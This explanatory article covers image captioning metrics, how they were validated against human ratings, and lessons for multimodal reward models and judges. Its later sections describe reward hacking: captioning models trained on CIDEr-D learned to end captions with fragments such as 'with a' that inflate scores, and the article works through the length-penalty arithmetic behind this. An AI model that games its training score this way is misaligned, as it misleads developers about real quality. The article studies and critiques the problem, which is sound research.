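# What the failures of image captioning metrics teach about visual grounding in multimodal reward models and judges

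## Image descriptions, automatic scores and agreement with people

Image captioning means describing in words what a picture shows. Captioning software helps people with impaired sight and makes collections of pictures searchable. Its developers need to know whether a new version describes pictures better than the old one. Asking people is slow, so for more than a decade researchers have used programs to score captions and have checked the scores against human judgments of the same captions. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) took from October 2024 to February 2025 to collect 6,522 human judgments on detailed captions, which took an average of 142 seconds each.

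Automatic scores are now used for more than evaluating image captions. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and write text, answer questions about photographs and charts. Other models score those answers, and developers use the scores to train the next VLM. The older captioning metrics had well-documented weaknesses, but it is much less clear how many of these the newer scoring models share.

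### One photograph, three captions

Take a photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence, and three machine-written captions for it:

- "Two horses stand by a fence." This is correct but plain.
- "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence while a farmer in a straw hat looks on." This is detailed, but there is no farmer in the picture.
- "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence, one resting its head on the top rail." This is detailed and correct.

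The farmer is a hallucination. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) defines hallucinations as information, objects or details in a caption that are not present in the image. The opposite is visual grounding, which means that what the caption states depends on what the image shows. Scores can also be grounded or ungrounded. A low score for the farmer caption is grounded if it would be higher with a farmer in the image.

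Many scorers never receive the photograph and work only from reference captions, which are descriptions of the same image written by people. For the most widely used set, *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid crowd workers to write five references per image. The instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. A worker who followed them would mention the horses and the fence and probably leave out the resting head. A scorer that has only such references can't distinguish the head on the rail from the farmer, because no reference contains the words for either.

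People also want several things from a caption at once. Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to weigh precision (does the text match the image?) and informativeness (does it cover what is important?), and to penalize hallucinations strictly. They first asked for ratings from 1 to 5, but the grades were inconsistent, so they asked which of two captions was better instead. Different annotators who judged the same 400 comparisons still agreed only 78% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreements to differences of opinion about which parts of an image deserve emphasis. Since people disagree with each other, no automatic score should be expected to match their judgments perfectly.

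### Three kinds of scorer

A caption metric automatically scores how well a caption describes an image. Reference-based metrics compare the caption with human-written captions of the same image, mostly by shared words or similar meaning. Reference-free metrics compare the caption directly with the image.

A multimodal reward model scores more than captions. *MSRL* (2026) defines it as a function r(x, y) that assigns one number to a response y, given an input x that includes an image. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026)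 points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next, because only the difference between scores counts.

A VLM judge is a general-purpose VLM prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade a single one. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their judges the image and the caption, sometimes with references, and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. They averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and divided by nine. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 thus returns 7.4/9, or 0.82. This avoids the many ties that would result from using only the digit the model would print.

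The terms "reward model" and "judge" are not settled. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) classes VLMs that write out a verdict as "generative" reward models and contrasts them with "discriminative" ones, which output scores directly. A judge fine-tuned on human preferences is a borderline case.

All of these scorers can be used to measure a model or to train it. Training places very different demands on a scorer because it searches for captions that score well, while in measurement the scorer just rates the captions it is given.

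### How researchers check a score

The usual check is to collect captions that people have rated, score them automatically and see whether the scores agree with the ratings. In this example, the horse photograph has a fourth caption, "A man rides a bicycle down a city street," which belongs to a different photograph. The ratings and scores below are made up for illustration.

| Caption | People's rating (1 to 5) | Metric's score |
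|---|---|---|
| Detailed and correct | 5 | 0.9 |
| Correct but plain | 4 | 0.6 |
| Detailed, with the invented farmer | 2 | 0.8 |
| Caption of another photograph | 1 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation here is 0.72. It measures how close the points come to a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect fit to a rising line).

Kendall's tau (τ) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at order. Four captions form six pairs. A pair is concordant if the metric and people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n captions, and no ties,

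τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 5/6, or 83%. Human ratings contain many ties, so caption researchers mostly report the variants τ_b and τ_c, which handle ties differently, and often multiply the values by 100.

A τ of 0.67 would be an excellent result in this field, but the one discordant pair comes from ranking the caption with an invented farmer above the plain caption, which is less detailed but correct. Another metric could get the same 0.67 by swapping the two correct captions while ranking the one with the farmer below both.

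The bicycle caption also inflates the metric's score. It appears in three of the six pairs, all of them easy. Without it, two of the three remaining pairs are in the right order and τ drops to 0.33. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in real benchmarks. They split τ exactly into two terms, one for detecting the captions with the lowest human rating, most of which are obvious mismatches, and one for ranking the rest. On Polaris, a widely used test set, detection accounts for about 70% of the best metric's τ. Recent metrics are all nearly perfect at detection, so most of the published τ doesn't distinguish between them. Detection on Polaris and a sister set barely requires the image. Comparing the caption's text with the closest reference was enough to rank captions whose only rating was the lowest below the others about 98% of the time.

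*BEiTScore* (2026) reports that one stage of training its reference-free metric made almost no difference to the metric's correlations with human judgments. The paper's explanation is that the benchmarks used to measure these correlations mostly reward an overall match between an image and a fairly short caption.

The results so far measure caption-level agreement. A developer choosing between two captioning models cares more about system-level agreement, which is whether the score ranks whole models as people do. Two methods with similar caption-level agreement can differ much more at the system level. In the comparisons that Cheng and colleagues collected, a rule that picks the longer caption matched the human verdict 58.5% of the time, with ties allowed as a verdict, and the VLM GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched it 62.8% of the time. Yet when the researchers ranked the captioning models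 by each method, the length rule's ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the human one and GPT-4o's had 0.93. Random errors cancel out over hundreds of captions, but the length rule's errors don't because they favor the same wordy models every time.

System-level correlations can look more reliable than they are, because each model counts as a single data point. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used twelve captioning systems, too few to distinguish a Pearson correlation of 0.44 from zero.

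Metrics that learn from human ratings may also be tested on data they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues found 68% of the Polaris test samples, nearly always with the same ratings, in the training set of a related collection. A metric called Pearl scored 61.3 on Polaris after training on that collection and 57.6 after training on a cleaned copy, which moved it from first place to twelfth. This overlap distorts comparisons across collections. It doesn't affect the results in the papers that introduced these metrics, because those papers used test sets that had almost no overlap with the training data.

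### What changes when a model trains on the score

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train on a score. The model writes several captions for a photograph and the scorer gives each one a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the high-scoring captions become more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next photograph, thousands of times over. Nobody needs to show the model a good caption. In the common version that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximizes

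average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two models give to their outputs, and β sets how much straying costs.

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task better. Wang and colleagues define it more strictly: the true objective, which nobody can compute, has to get worse while its proxy improves. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, where the score is no longer reliable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

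In the table, the metric gets one pair in six wrong. Used as a training signal, it gives a model 0.2 points for adding an invented farmer to a plain caption and 0.3 for adding the resting head, so in principle it favors the accurate detail. But the model has to make out the head in the picture to add it, while it can guess from text alone that a farmer might be near horses. Which habit the model picks up depends on which is easier to learn, and a correlation of 0.72 doesn't measure that.

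Caption researchers anticipated some of this. In 2015, Chen and colleagues used the term "gaming" for sentences that score well on metrics but that people judge to be poor, and they adopted a modified version of the CIDEr metric to make gaming harder.

Picking the best of several finished answers is a milder search of the same kind. Li and colleagues had VLMs write 16 candidates per prompt and used reward models to choose among them. A reward model's rank on the standard benchmark did not predict how useful its choices were.

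### Four questions for any scorer

The best way to test whether a metric or reward model catches subtle errors is with a minimal-error pair, a correct caption and a copy with one small mistake. Li and colleagues change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence", which keeps length and style the same. They also trained two reward models on separate halves of such edits. The two tied on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Caption metrics can also score alike on a general test and differ on subtle errors. In figures compiled by Sarto and colleagues, the word-matching metrics METEOR and CIDEr are one point apart on Pascal-50S, a set of human preferences (81.1% and 80.1%), but almost 16 points apart on FOIL, a set of captions with one wrong word (70.1% and 85.7%).

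**The human raters for Pascal-50S did not see the image.** For *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) showed crowd workers a reference caption and two other sentences, and asked which of the two was more similar to the reference. Some workers commented that they were imagining the scene. The researchers left out the image deliberately, because they wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write, which they knew was different from what people like best. A decade later, Sarto and colleagues described the same data as judgments of which caption better describes the image. The workers were never asked that question, and a metric could agree with all of them without either the metric or the workers using the image.

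**Does the score need the image?** A metric can take an image as input without using it. Cui and colleagues trained a metric to tell human captions from machine ones, with the photograph among its inputs. In its simplest form it separated the two very well, but it also gave high scores to human captions of other photographs, because it had learned what human writing looks like. This version would still have passed the standard check, since its system-level correlation with human judgments was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best older metric. Adding mismatched and scrambled captions to the training data made the metric more robust and raised the correlation to 0.94. Two tests directly check whether a scorer uses the image. A blind test scores the same answers with the image removed or blanked, and an image-swap test scores them with an unrelated image. If the scores hardly change, the scorer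 was relying on something else.

**Does the score stay reliable when a model is trained on it?** Agreement with people on a fixed set of captions can't answer this, because training produces captions that no fixed set contains. The direct test is to train a model on the score and assess the result by other means. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this and reports runs in which the reward kept rising while the assessed quality fell. A larger VLM assessed the quality, because people could not have rated thousands of answers from hundreds of checkpoints. That VLM is also a judge, so the other three questions apply to it too.

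## The first caption metrics and how they were checked

*Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) proposed having programs rank existing captions, which avoided the need to score new sentences. A program would get a photograph and a pool of human captions, and researchers would check how high it ranked the right one. The dataset for this task, Flickr8K, has 8,000 photographs with five captions each. In a 2015 summary, Hodosh and colleagues reported that measures for ranking were more accurate and robust than those proposed for generated sentences.

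Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), who described a neural captioning system from Google in *Show and Tell*, thought ranking was not worth pursuing because the more complex a photograph is, the less likely it is that any sentence in a fixed pool fits it. Captioning programs were also writing their own sentences by then, so researchers needed a way to score new sentences.

### Scores from translation and summarization

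Researchers in translation and summarization already had automatic scores that compared machine output with texts people had written from the same source. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2016) describes a common view at the time that captioning was like translation, with the image as the source language. The new caption collections also had several human references per image, so the existing software could run on them. *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (Elliott and Keller, 2014) notes that, besides asking people, researchers typically used the simplest version of the translation metric BLEU.

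BLEU, from 2002, measures how much of the machine's text also occurs in the references. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the caption's n-grams that occur in a reference. Repeats count only as often as they occur in a single reference, so "the the the" usually gets credit for one "the". The score is

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

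where b is a penalty for texts that are shorter than the references.

The plain caption from the horse photograph, "Two horses stand by a fence", shares five of its six words with a single reference, "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence", and one of its five word pairs ("horses stand"). No run of three words matches, so p₃ is zero and the caption gets a BLEU-4 of zero even though it is correct. Translation researchers mostly avoid this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set. BLEU performs poorly on single sentences, as Chen and colleagues warned, and caption researchers often used BLEU-1 (single words only) or a smoothed version instead.

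ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries from 2004, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the machine's text. The version used for captions, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here the sequence is "two horses stand a fence", which makes up 5/6 of the caption and 5/8 of the reference, for a score of 0.70. METEOR, a translation metric from 2005, matches words between the two sentences and also accepts synonyms, paraphrases and other forms of the same word. The score drops if the matching words are scattered over many fragments.

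Of the three metrics, METEOR agreed best with human judgments. Elliott and Keller compared the metrics with human ratings on Flickr8K and found a rank correlation of 0.52 for METEOR, about 0.43 for a version of ROUGE and for smoothed BLEU, and 0.35 for BLEU-1. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists later comparisons that also favored METEOR over BLEU. Most captioning papers were therefore using one of the weakest metrics available, BLEU.

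### CIDEr

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to reward captions that resemble what most people would write. BLEU gives "a" and "horse" the same credit, although almost every caption contains "a". CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight,

weight = (its share of the sentence's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it).

The sentence becomes a list of weights, or vector. CIDEr computes the cosine between the caption's vector and each reference's vector, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the sentences share no n-grams. It averages the cosines over the references for each n-gram length from one to four words, then averages the four results.

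To score the horse caption, CIDEr first reduces words to their stems, so "horses" becomes "horse". Suppose there are 1,000 images. "A" occurs in the references for all of them, "horse", "fence", "cow", "rail" and "farmer" each occur in the references for 10, and every other word occurs in the references for 100. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 0 for "a", 2 for the five rarer words and 1 for the rest. Sentence length and the base of the logarithm cancel out in the cosine.

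The caption's squared weights add up to 11 and the reference's to 13. The shared words "two", "horse", "stand" and "fence" contribute 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the cosine for single words is 10/√(11 × 13), or 0.84. If all word pairs are equally rare, the one shared pair gives a cosine of 1/√(5 × 7), or 0.17. The cosines for runs of three and four words are zero, and the average of the four values is 0.25.

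The COCO evaluation server, which scored captions for the whole field, used a variant of CIDEr called CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues had noticed that a model could raise its CIDEr score by repeating high-confidence words in long captions. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeated n-grams and lowers the score when the caption's length differs from the reference's. It also drops stemming, so captions need the correct word forms, and multiplies the score by ten. Its rank correlation with the original CIDEr is 0.94.

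### SPICE

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) argued that sharing n-grams is neither necessary nor sufficient for two captions to share a meaning. In one of its examples, one caption has a girl "standing on top of a" tennis court and the other has a giraffe "standing on top of a" green field. The captions describe very different scenes, but all the n-gram metrics rate them as highly similar.

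SPICE compares statements instead of word sequences. A grammar parser and nine hand-written rules turn each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. By the pattern of the paper's own examples, the horse caption becomes five tuples:

(horse), (fence), (horse, two), (horse, stand), (horse, by, fence).

The reference becomes seven, because it also contains (horse, brown) and (fence, red), and has "beside" where the caption has "by". If there are several references, SPICE merges their graphs into one. It then counts matching tuples and accepts synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that doesn't cover prepositions. A tuple with one wrong part gets no credit. Here four tuples match, which is 4/5 of the caption's (precision, P) and 4/7 of the reference's (recall, R). The score is

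SPICE = 2PR/(P + R) = 0.67.

The same arithmetic works for three variations on the caption. The photograph shows a rail, but no farmer or cows.

| Caption | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Two horses stand by a fence. | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a rail. | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a farmer. | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Two cows stand by a fence. | 0.13 | 0.17 |

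Both metrics lower the score for the wrong animal, and SPICE lowers it much more because four of the caption's five tuples contain the horse. But each metric lowers the score by the same amount for the true detail as for the invented one. None of the five metrics takes the image as input, and Anderson and colleagues state that they treat caption evaluation as a purely linguistic task.

### The human ratings

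Researchers checked these metrics on a small number of datasets, most of which are still standard.

- Flickr8K-Expert: three experts per caption rated 5,822 captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors).
- Flickr8K-CF: crowd workers gave 145,000 yes-or-no answers on whether a caption describes an image, for 48,000 pairs of image and caption.
- Composite: crowd workers rated almost 12,000 captions of Flickr and COCO images from 1 to 5. Some of the captions came from people and some from two captioning models.
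- Pascal-50S: crowd workers compared 4,000 pairs of captions.
- The 2015 COCO challenge: crowd workers gave 255,000 answers to five questions about the captions of 15 competing systems, with human and random captions for comparison.

On Flickr8K-Expert, Anderson and colleagues measured a Kendall's τ of 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.42 for METEOR, 0.32 for both ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, and 0.14 for BLEU-4. Two human experts had a τ of 0.73 with each other. Without ties, a τ of 0.45 would mean that the metric puts about 73% of caption pairs in the right order, and 0.73 would mean about 87%. SPICE's lead over CIDEr is much smaller than the gap between either metric and the human experts.

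The captions in Flickr8K-Expert are also an odd sample, because people wrote all of them for the collection and a retrieval system then matched them to images. Only 158 of the 5,822 pairs used one of the image's own reference captions, and Anderson and colleagues removed those. The other 5,664 captions describe other photographs, though some happen to fit the image they were paired with. A metric can therefore do well on this dataset without being tested on machine-written captions or the mistakes that captioning models make.

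Published values of τ are hard to compare across papers because choices about how to calculate it matter more than the differences between the leading metrics. Kilickaya and colleagues report 0.56 for SPICE on the same ratings. In *CLIPScore*, a paper on a later metric that compares captions with the image, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the older results and found several causes for the discrepancies. Some papers use τ_b and others τ_c. Some count the three experts' ratings separately and others average them first, which alone raises SPICE from 0.45 to 0.53. On Composite, some of the rated captions are also among the references. Leaving them in raises CIDEr's τ_c from 0.38 to 0.52, because an exact copy of a reference almost always scores high.

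### Machines beat people in the 2015 COCO challenge

The organizers of the COCO challenge ranked the teams by CIDEr and then had people evaluate the captions. Vinyals and colleagues came first on CIDEr and tied for first with a Microsoft team in the human evaluation. The organizers also scored a set of human captions as if it were another entry. The automatic scores below use five reference captions per image.

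| | Google's entry | Human captions |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| METEOR | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.530 | 0.484 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Judged as good as or better than a human caption | 27% | 64% |
| Passed as human-written | 32% | 68% |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Amount of detail (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The best machine scored higher than the human captions on all four metrics, but people preferred the human captions by a wide margin. On CIDEr, the human captions would have ranked eighth. More references helped only somewhat. With 40 per image, the human captions ranked third on METEOR, sixth on CIDEr, eleventh on ROUGE-L and thirteenth on BLEU-4, out of 16. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), a survey of the field, took this result as dramatic evidence that captioning needed better metrics.

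CIDEr can be partly defended on the grounds that it measures how typical a caption is, and a single person's caption needn't be typical. Chen and colleagues found that people reliably mention an elephant if there is one, but use a word like "bright" inconsistently. A person who picks an unusual but accurate word loses points, while a model that has learned the most common phrasing doesn't. The Google system relied heavily on common phrasing. In an earlier version, its top caption was an exact copy of a training caption 80% of the time. But one of the five questions to the crowd workers was whether a caption was similar to a human description, which is close to what CIDEr is meant to measure, and human captions won on that question too, by 35% to 23%.

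SPICE did much better on this data. Anderson and colleagues compared each metric's average scores with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. The Pearson correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. SPICE was also the only metric to rank the human captions first and the only one to identify the top five captioning systems correctly. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores had a clear negative correlation with the amount of detail in a system's captions.

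The size of SPICE's lead is less certain than it looks. The correlation covers 16 points, and one of them, the set of human captions, scored 64% when no machine scored above 27%. A point that far from the rest has a lot of influence on a Pearson correlation, and SPICE is the only metric that places it correctly.

### Why later papers had only twelve systems

Anderson and colleagues could use all 15 entries because the organizers ran the SPICE code for them. The teams' captions for the test images were not public, so Cui and colleagues used the ones for the validation images. Three teams had not submitted validation captions, which left twelve systems. Other researchers adopted the same setup.

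With so few points, the usual 95% interval around SPICE's correlation of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. People also judged the test captions, while the metric scored the validation captions, so this method works only if each team used the same model for both. Hessel and colleagues found two submissions with identical validation captions whose test captions differ and get significantly different scores. At least one team must have switched models, and there may be only eleven distinct systems.

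They also point out that a good result on this test can easily arise by chance. A researcher who tries ten versions of a metric on twelve systems and reports the best one has a fair chance of getting a high correlation from noise alone, and the same is true of a whole field that keeps reusing the same twelve systems. Hessel and colleagues concluded that the test is probably no longer useful for close comparisons between metrics, but they reported their own results on it because it was the standard procedure.

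### Easy and hard pairs

Anderson and colleagues mention that judging captions against a reference instead of the image, as the Pascal-50S workers did, may add noise if the references vary in quality. They add that nobody had studied how much difference this makes. The choice of wrong captions is a separate problem. In a quarter of the pairs, one caption describes the image and the other is a randomly picked human caption of a different image. With five references, almost every metric gets more than 95% of these pairs right. A caption about a bus shares so few words with references about horses that even BLEU-1 scores it lower than the correct caption.

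In another quarter of the pairs, both captions are correct and written by humans. On these pairs, the metrics agree with the workers only 62% to 65% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Some of the pairs are surely close to a tie, so we can't expect 100% agreement. Vedantam and colleagues estimated that people would reach 90% over all the pairs, compared with 82% for CIDEr.

The choice of human judgments also affects results on the hard pairs, where both captions are correct. Pascal-50S comes with a second, rarely used set of judgments, which Hessel and colleagues used by mistake in the first version of their paper. On that set, picking the longer caption agreed with people 65% of the time, more often than any metric in the comparison, but on the usual set it does no better than chance.

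The earlier checks did not test metrics on wrong captions that are almost right. Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016), in *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*, built such captions to test captioning systems, because they suspected that the existing metrics were too coarse. Kilickaya and colleagues used them to test the metrics themselves, which had to score the correct caption higher than the wrong one. Each wrong caption was made from a correct caption of a Flickr30K photograph by replacing either the main person or the scene. For a photograph of a man in a life jacket in a small boat on a lake, one wrong caption has a woman in a blue shirt and headscarf in the boat. Another has the man in a small boat "on takeoff", which doesn't make sense.

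The table combines these results with those of Anderson and colleagues, which are in the first three columns of numbers. Anderson and colleagues used BLEU-1, while Kilickaya and colleagues used a smoothed version of BLEU.

| Metric | τ with expert ratings | Correct caption vs. caption of a random image | Two correct human captions | Scene replaced | Person replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.32 | 95% | 65% | 62% | 73% |
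| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 95% | 62% | 63% | 78% |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 98% | 64% | 69% | 77% |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 98% | 62% | 83% | 78% |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 96% | 63% | 54% | 67% |

SPICE agrees best with the expert ratings but is barely above chance when the scene is wrong. CIDEr does best on wrong scenes, probably because it gives rare words more weight and words for a specific place are rare. Kilickaya and colleagues also tested the metrics on real captions of other photographs that share the person or the scene with the correct one. All the metrics except SPICE got 78% to 88% of those right. The images differ from those in Pascal-50S, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy clearly falls as the wrong caption gets closer to the right one.

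Kilickaya and colleagues suspect that SPICE has trouble because it is sensitive to wording. In one of their examples, changing "man" to "guy" and "jacket" to "vest" in a caption about a man in a life jacket lowers its SPICE score from 0.40 to zero and its CIDEr score from 2.19 to 0.65. SPICE's parser also makes mistakes, and once took "swimming" for an object and "dog" for its attribute. Adding "at sunset" to the life jacket caption barely lowers the score under any metric, although the reference doesn't mention a sunset. On the expert ratings, SPICE was very good at recognizing irrelevant captions but poor at telling bad captions from somewhat better ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance in much newer metrics a decade later.

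The paper's other contribution was to compare metrics with a proper significance test, the Williams test. Two metrics that score the same captions are not independent, so comparing their correlations with human judgments by eye is weak evidence that one is better. The Williams test accounts for how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other. Every pair of metrics differed significantly in how well they agreed with people, although with thousands of captions even small differences become significant. The result suggests that the metrics capture partly different things, but combining them helped only a little. The best combination was SPICE, METEOR and Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far apart two captions' words are in meaning. It raised the rank correlation on Flickr8K from 0.64 for SPICE alone to 0.66.

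### The case for the metrics

All of these researchers knew that people judged captions better than metrics did. Vedantam and colleagues wanted an automatic metric because human studies are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. The COCO organizers needed 255,000 human answers to rank 15 systems once, and a team developing a captioning model may want to compare dozens of versions. A program gives the same caption the same score every time. The evaluation server also ended the confusion caused by different implementations of the same metric, and it made overfitting harder by keeping the test references private. The later survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) credits shared benchmarks with helping the field learn which directions were worth pursuing.

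The scores were good enough to detect large differences in quality. Vedantam and colleagues evaluated five older captioning programs with both human judges and CIDEr, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that a better automatic score generally meant a better captioning system. Their own system's BLEU-4 score had risen by eight points since its first version, and nearly all the captions had improved in a small sample of images they checked. SPICE could also show what a system was bad at. It showed that the systems of 2015 could hardly count. On tuples with numbers, human captions scored 0.095, the best system's captions 0.033 and Google's 0.005.

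CIDEr and SPICE also improved on BLEU, which most papers would otherwise have used. CIDEr has lasted particularly well. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still gives its formula as an evaluation metric for descriptions of traffic scenes.

Developers had already begun to tune their systems to CIDEr in 2015. Vinyals and colleagues used it to choose how many candidate sentences their model should keep while writing a caption. The best number was three, down from the 20 they had used before, and no other change raised their CIDEr score as much. It also cut the share of captions that exactly copied the training data from 80% to 60%. Tuning to the metric helped here, but they were only choosing among a few settings.

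## Training caption models to score well on CIDEr

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model directly on CIDEr, rather than only using the score to choose settings. Their method became standard in the field. Within two years, other researchers had noticed that some models trained this way got very high scores for captions that stop mid-sentence.

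### Self-critical sequence training

Developers had trained captioning models to imitate human captions by raising the probability of each word given the human-written words before it. In use, though, a model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, which it never saw in training. Developers also wanted high CIDEr scores, which imitation improves only indirectly. They couldn't simply replace the imitation objective with CIDEr, because CIDEr scores finished sentences. A tiny change to the model usually leaves the sentence and its score unchanged, so the score provides no gradient for training.

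Rennie and colleagues started with a model trained by imitation and then repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes a caption by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities (the sampled caption).
2. It writes another by always taking the most probable word (the greedy caption), as it would in use.
3. CIDEr-D scores both against the human references.
4. The training changes the model in the direction

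(r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × ∇ log p(sampled),

where r is the score, p(sampled) is the probability the model gave to the sampled caption, and ∇ log p(sampled) is the change that makes that caption more likely.

Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one, and less likely if it scores lower. If the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy one 1.0, the difference of 0.2 multiplies the update for every word in the sampled caption, whether or not that word helped. A word that had a probability of 0.3 gets an upward gradient of 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 on its logit, and the alternatives at that position get downward gradients in proportion to their probabilities. Subtracting the greedy score makes individual training steps much less noisy. It doesn't change their average direction, because the greedy score doesn't depend on which caption the model sampled.

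The table shows how one of their models scored after training on different metrics. Papers from this period multiply CIDEr-D by 100, so the 0.943 of Google's 2015 entry would be written as 94.3.

| Trained on | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| CIDEr-D | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
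| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Only training on CIDEr-D also raised all the other scores considerably. METEOR had agreed with human ratings better than BLEU or ROUGE, but training on it lowered the other three scores below their starting values. A combination of four stronger models trained on CIDEr-D scored 112.3 on the COCO server, where the previous record was 104.9.

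Some captions clearly improved. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the best models wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" before CIDEr training and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" after it. But Rennie and colleagues picked such examples themselves and did not collect human ratings.

### Captions that end in "with a"

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained models with the same method and found that 46.44% of one model's captions for the 5,000 validation images ended in a fragment such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". "A tall building with a clock tower with a" had a CIDEr score of 160.1. In a second model, which could focus on different parts of the image, the rate was 43.7%, and on the COCO server's test images it was 72.7%.

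They then cut off the fragments and scored the captions again.

| CIDEr | After imitation | After CIDEr training | Same captions without the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| Second model | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

Almost half of the improvement came from the fragments. Without them, both models scored lower on METEOR than before the CIDEr training.

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, called this reward hacking and found fragments that scored higher than human captions. For example, "A little girl holding a cat in a of a" scored 1.48, while the human caption "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat" scored 1.39.

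### Why a fragment raises the score

Li, Chen and Liu attribute the endings to the way CIDEr-D penalizes captions that are too short and gives very little weight to common phrases. A model can therefore bring a short caption to the right length by adding common words, with almost no penalty for the words themselves.

The length penalty multiplies the similarity to each reference by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between the caption and that reference. Vedantam and colleagues intended it to penalize long captions, but it also lowers the scores of short ones.

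As an example, the horse photograph again has the reference "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence", with the same word weights as before: 0 for "a", 2 for the rare nouns and 1 for most other words. Suppose that "with" and "with a" each occur in the references for half of all images, which gives each a weight of 0.3, and that every other word pair has a weight of 1. The last column is explained below.

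| Caption | Length factor | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-D with an end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two horses stand by a fence | 0.95 | 2.38 | 2.66 |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a | 1.00 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a rail | 0.99 | 2.11 | 2.07 |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a farmer | 0.99 | 2.11 | 2.07 |

The plain caption is two words shorter than the reference, which lowers its score by 5%. Adding "with a" removes that penalty. The added words match nothing in this reference and make the caption slightly less similar to it, but this lowers the score by less than the length penalty did. Without the length factor, adding them would reduce the score from 2.51 to 2.46. Real images have several references, and if one of them contains "with a", the match also raises the score.

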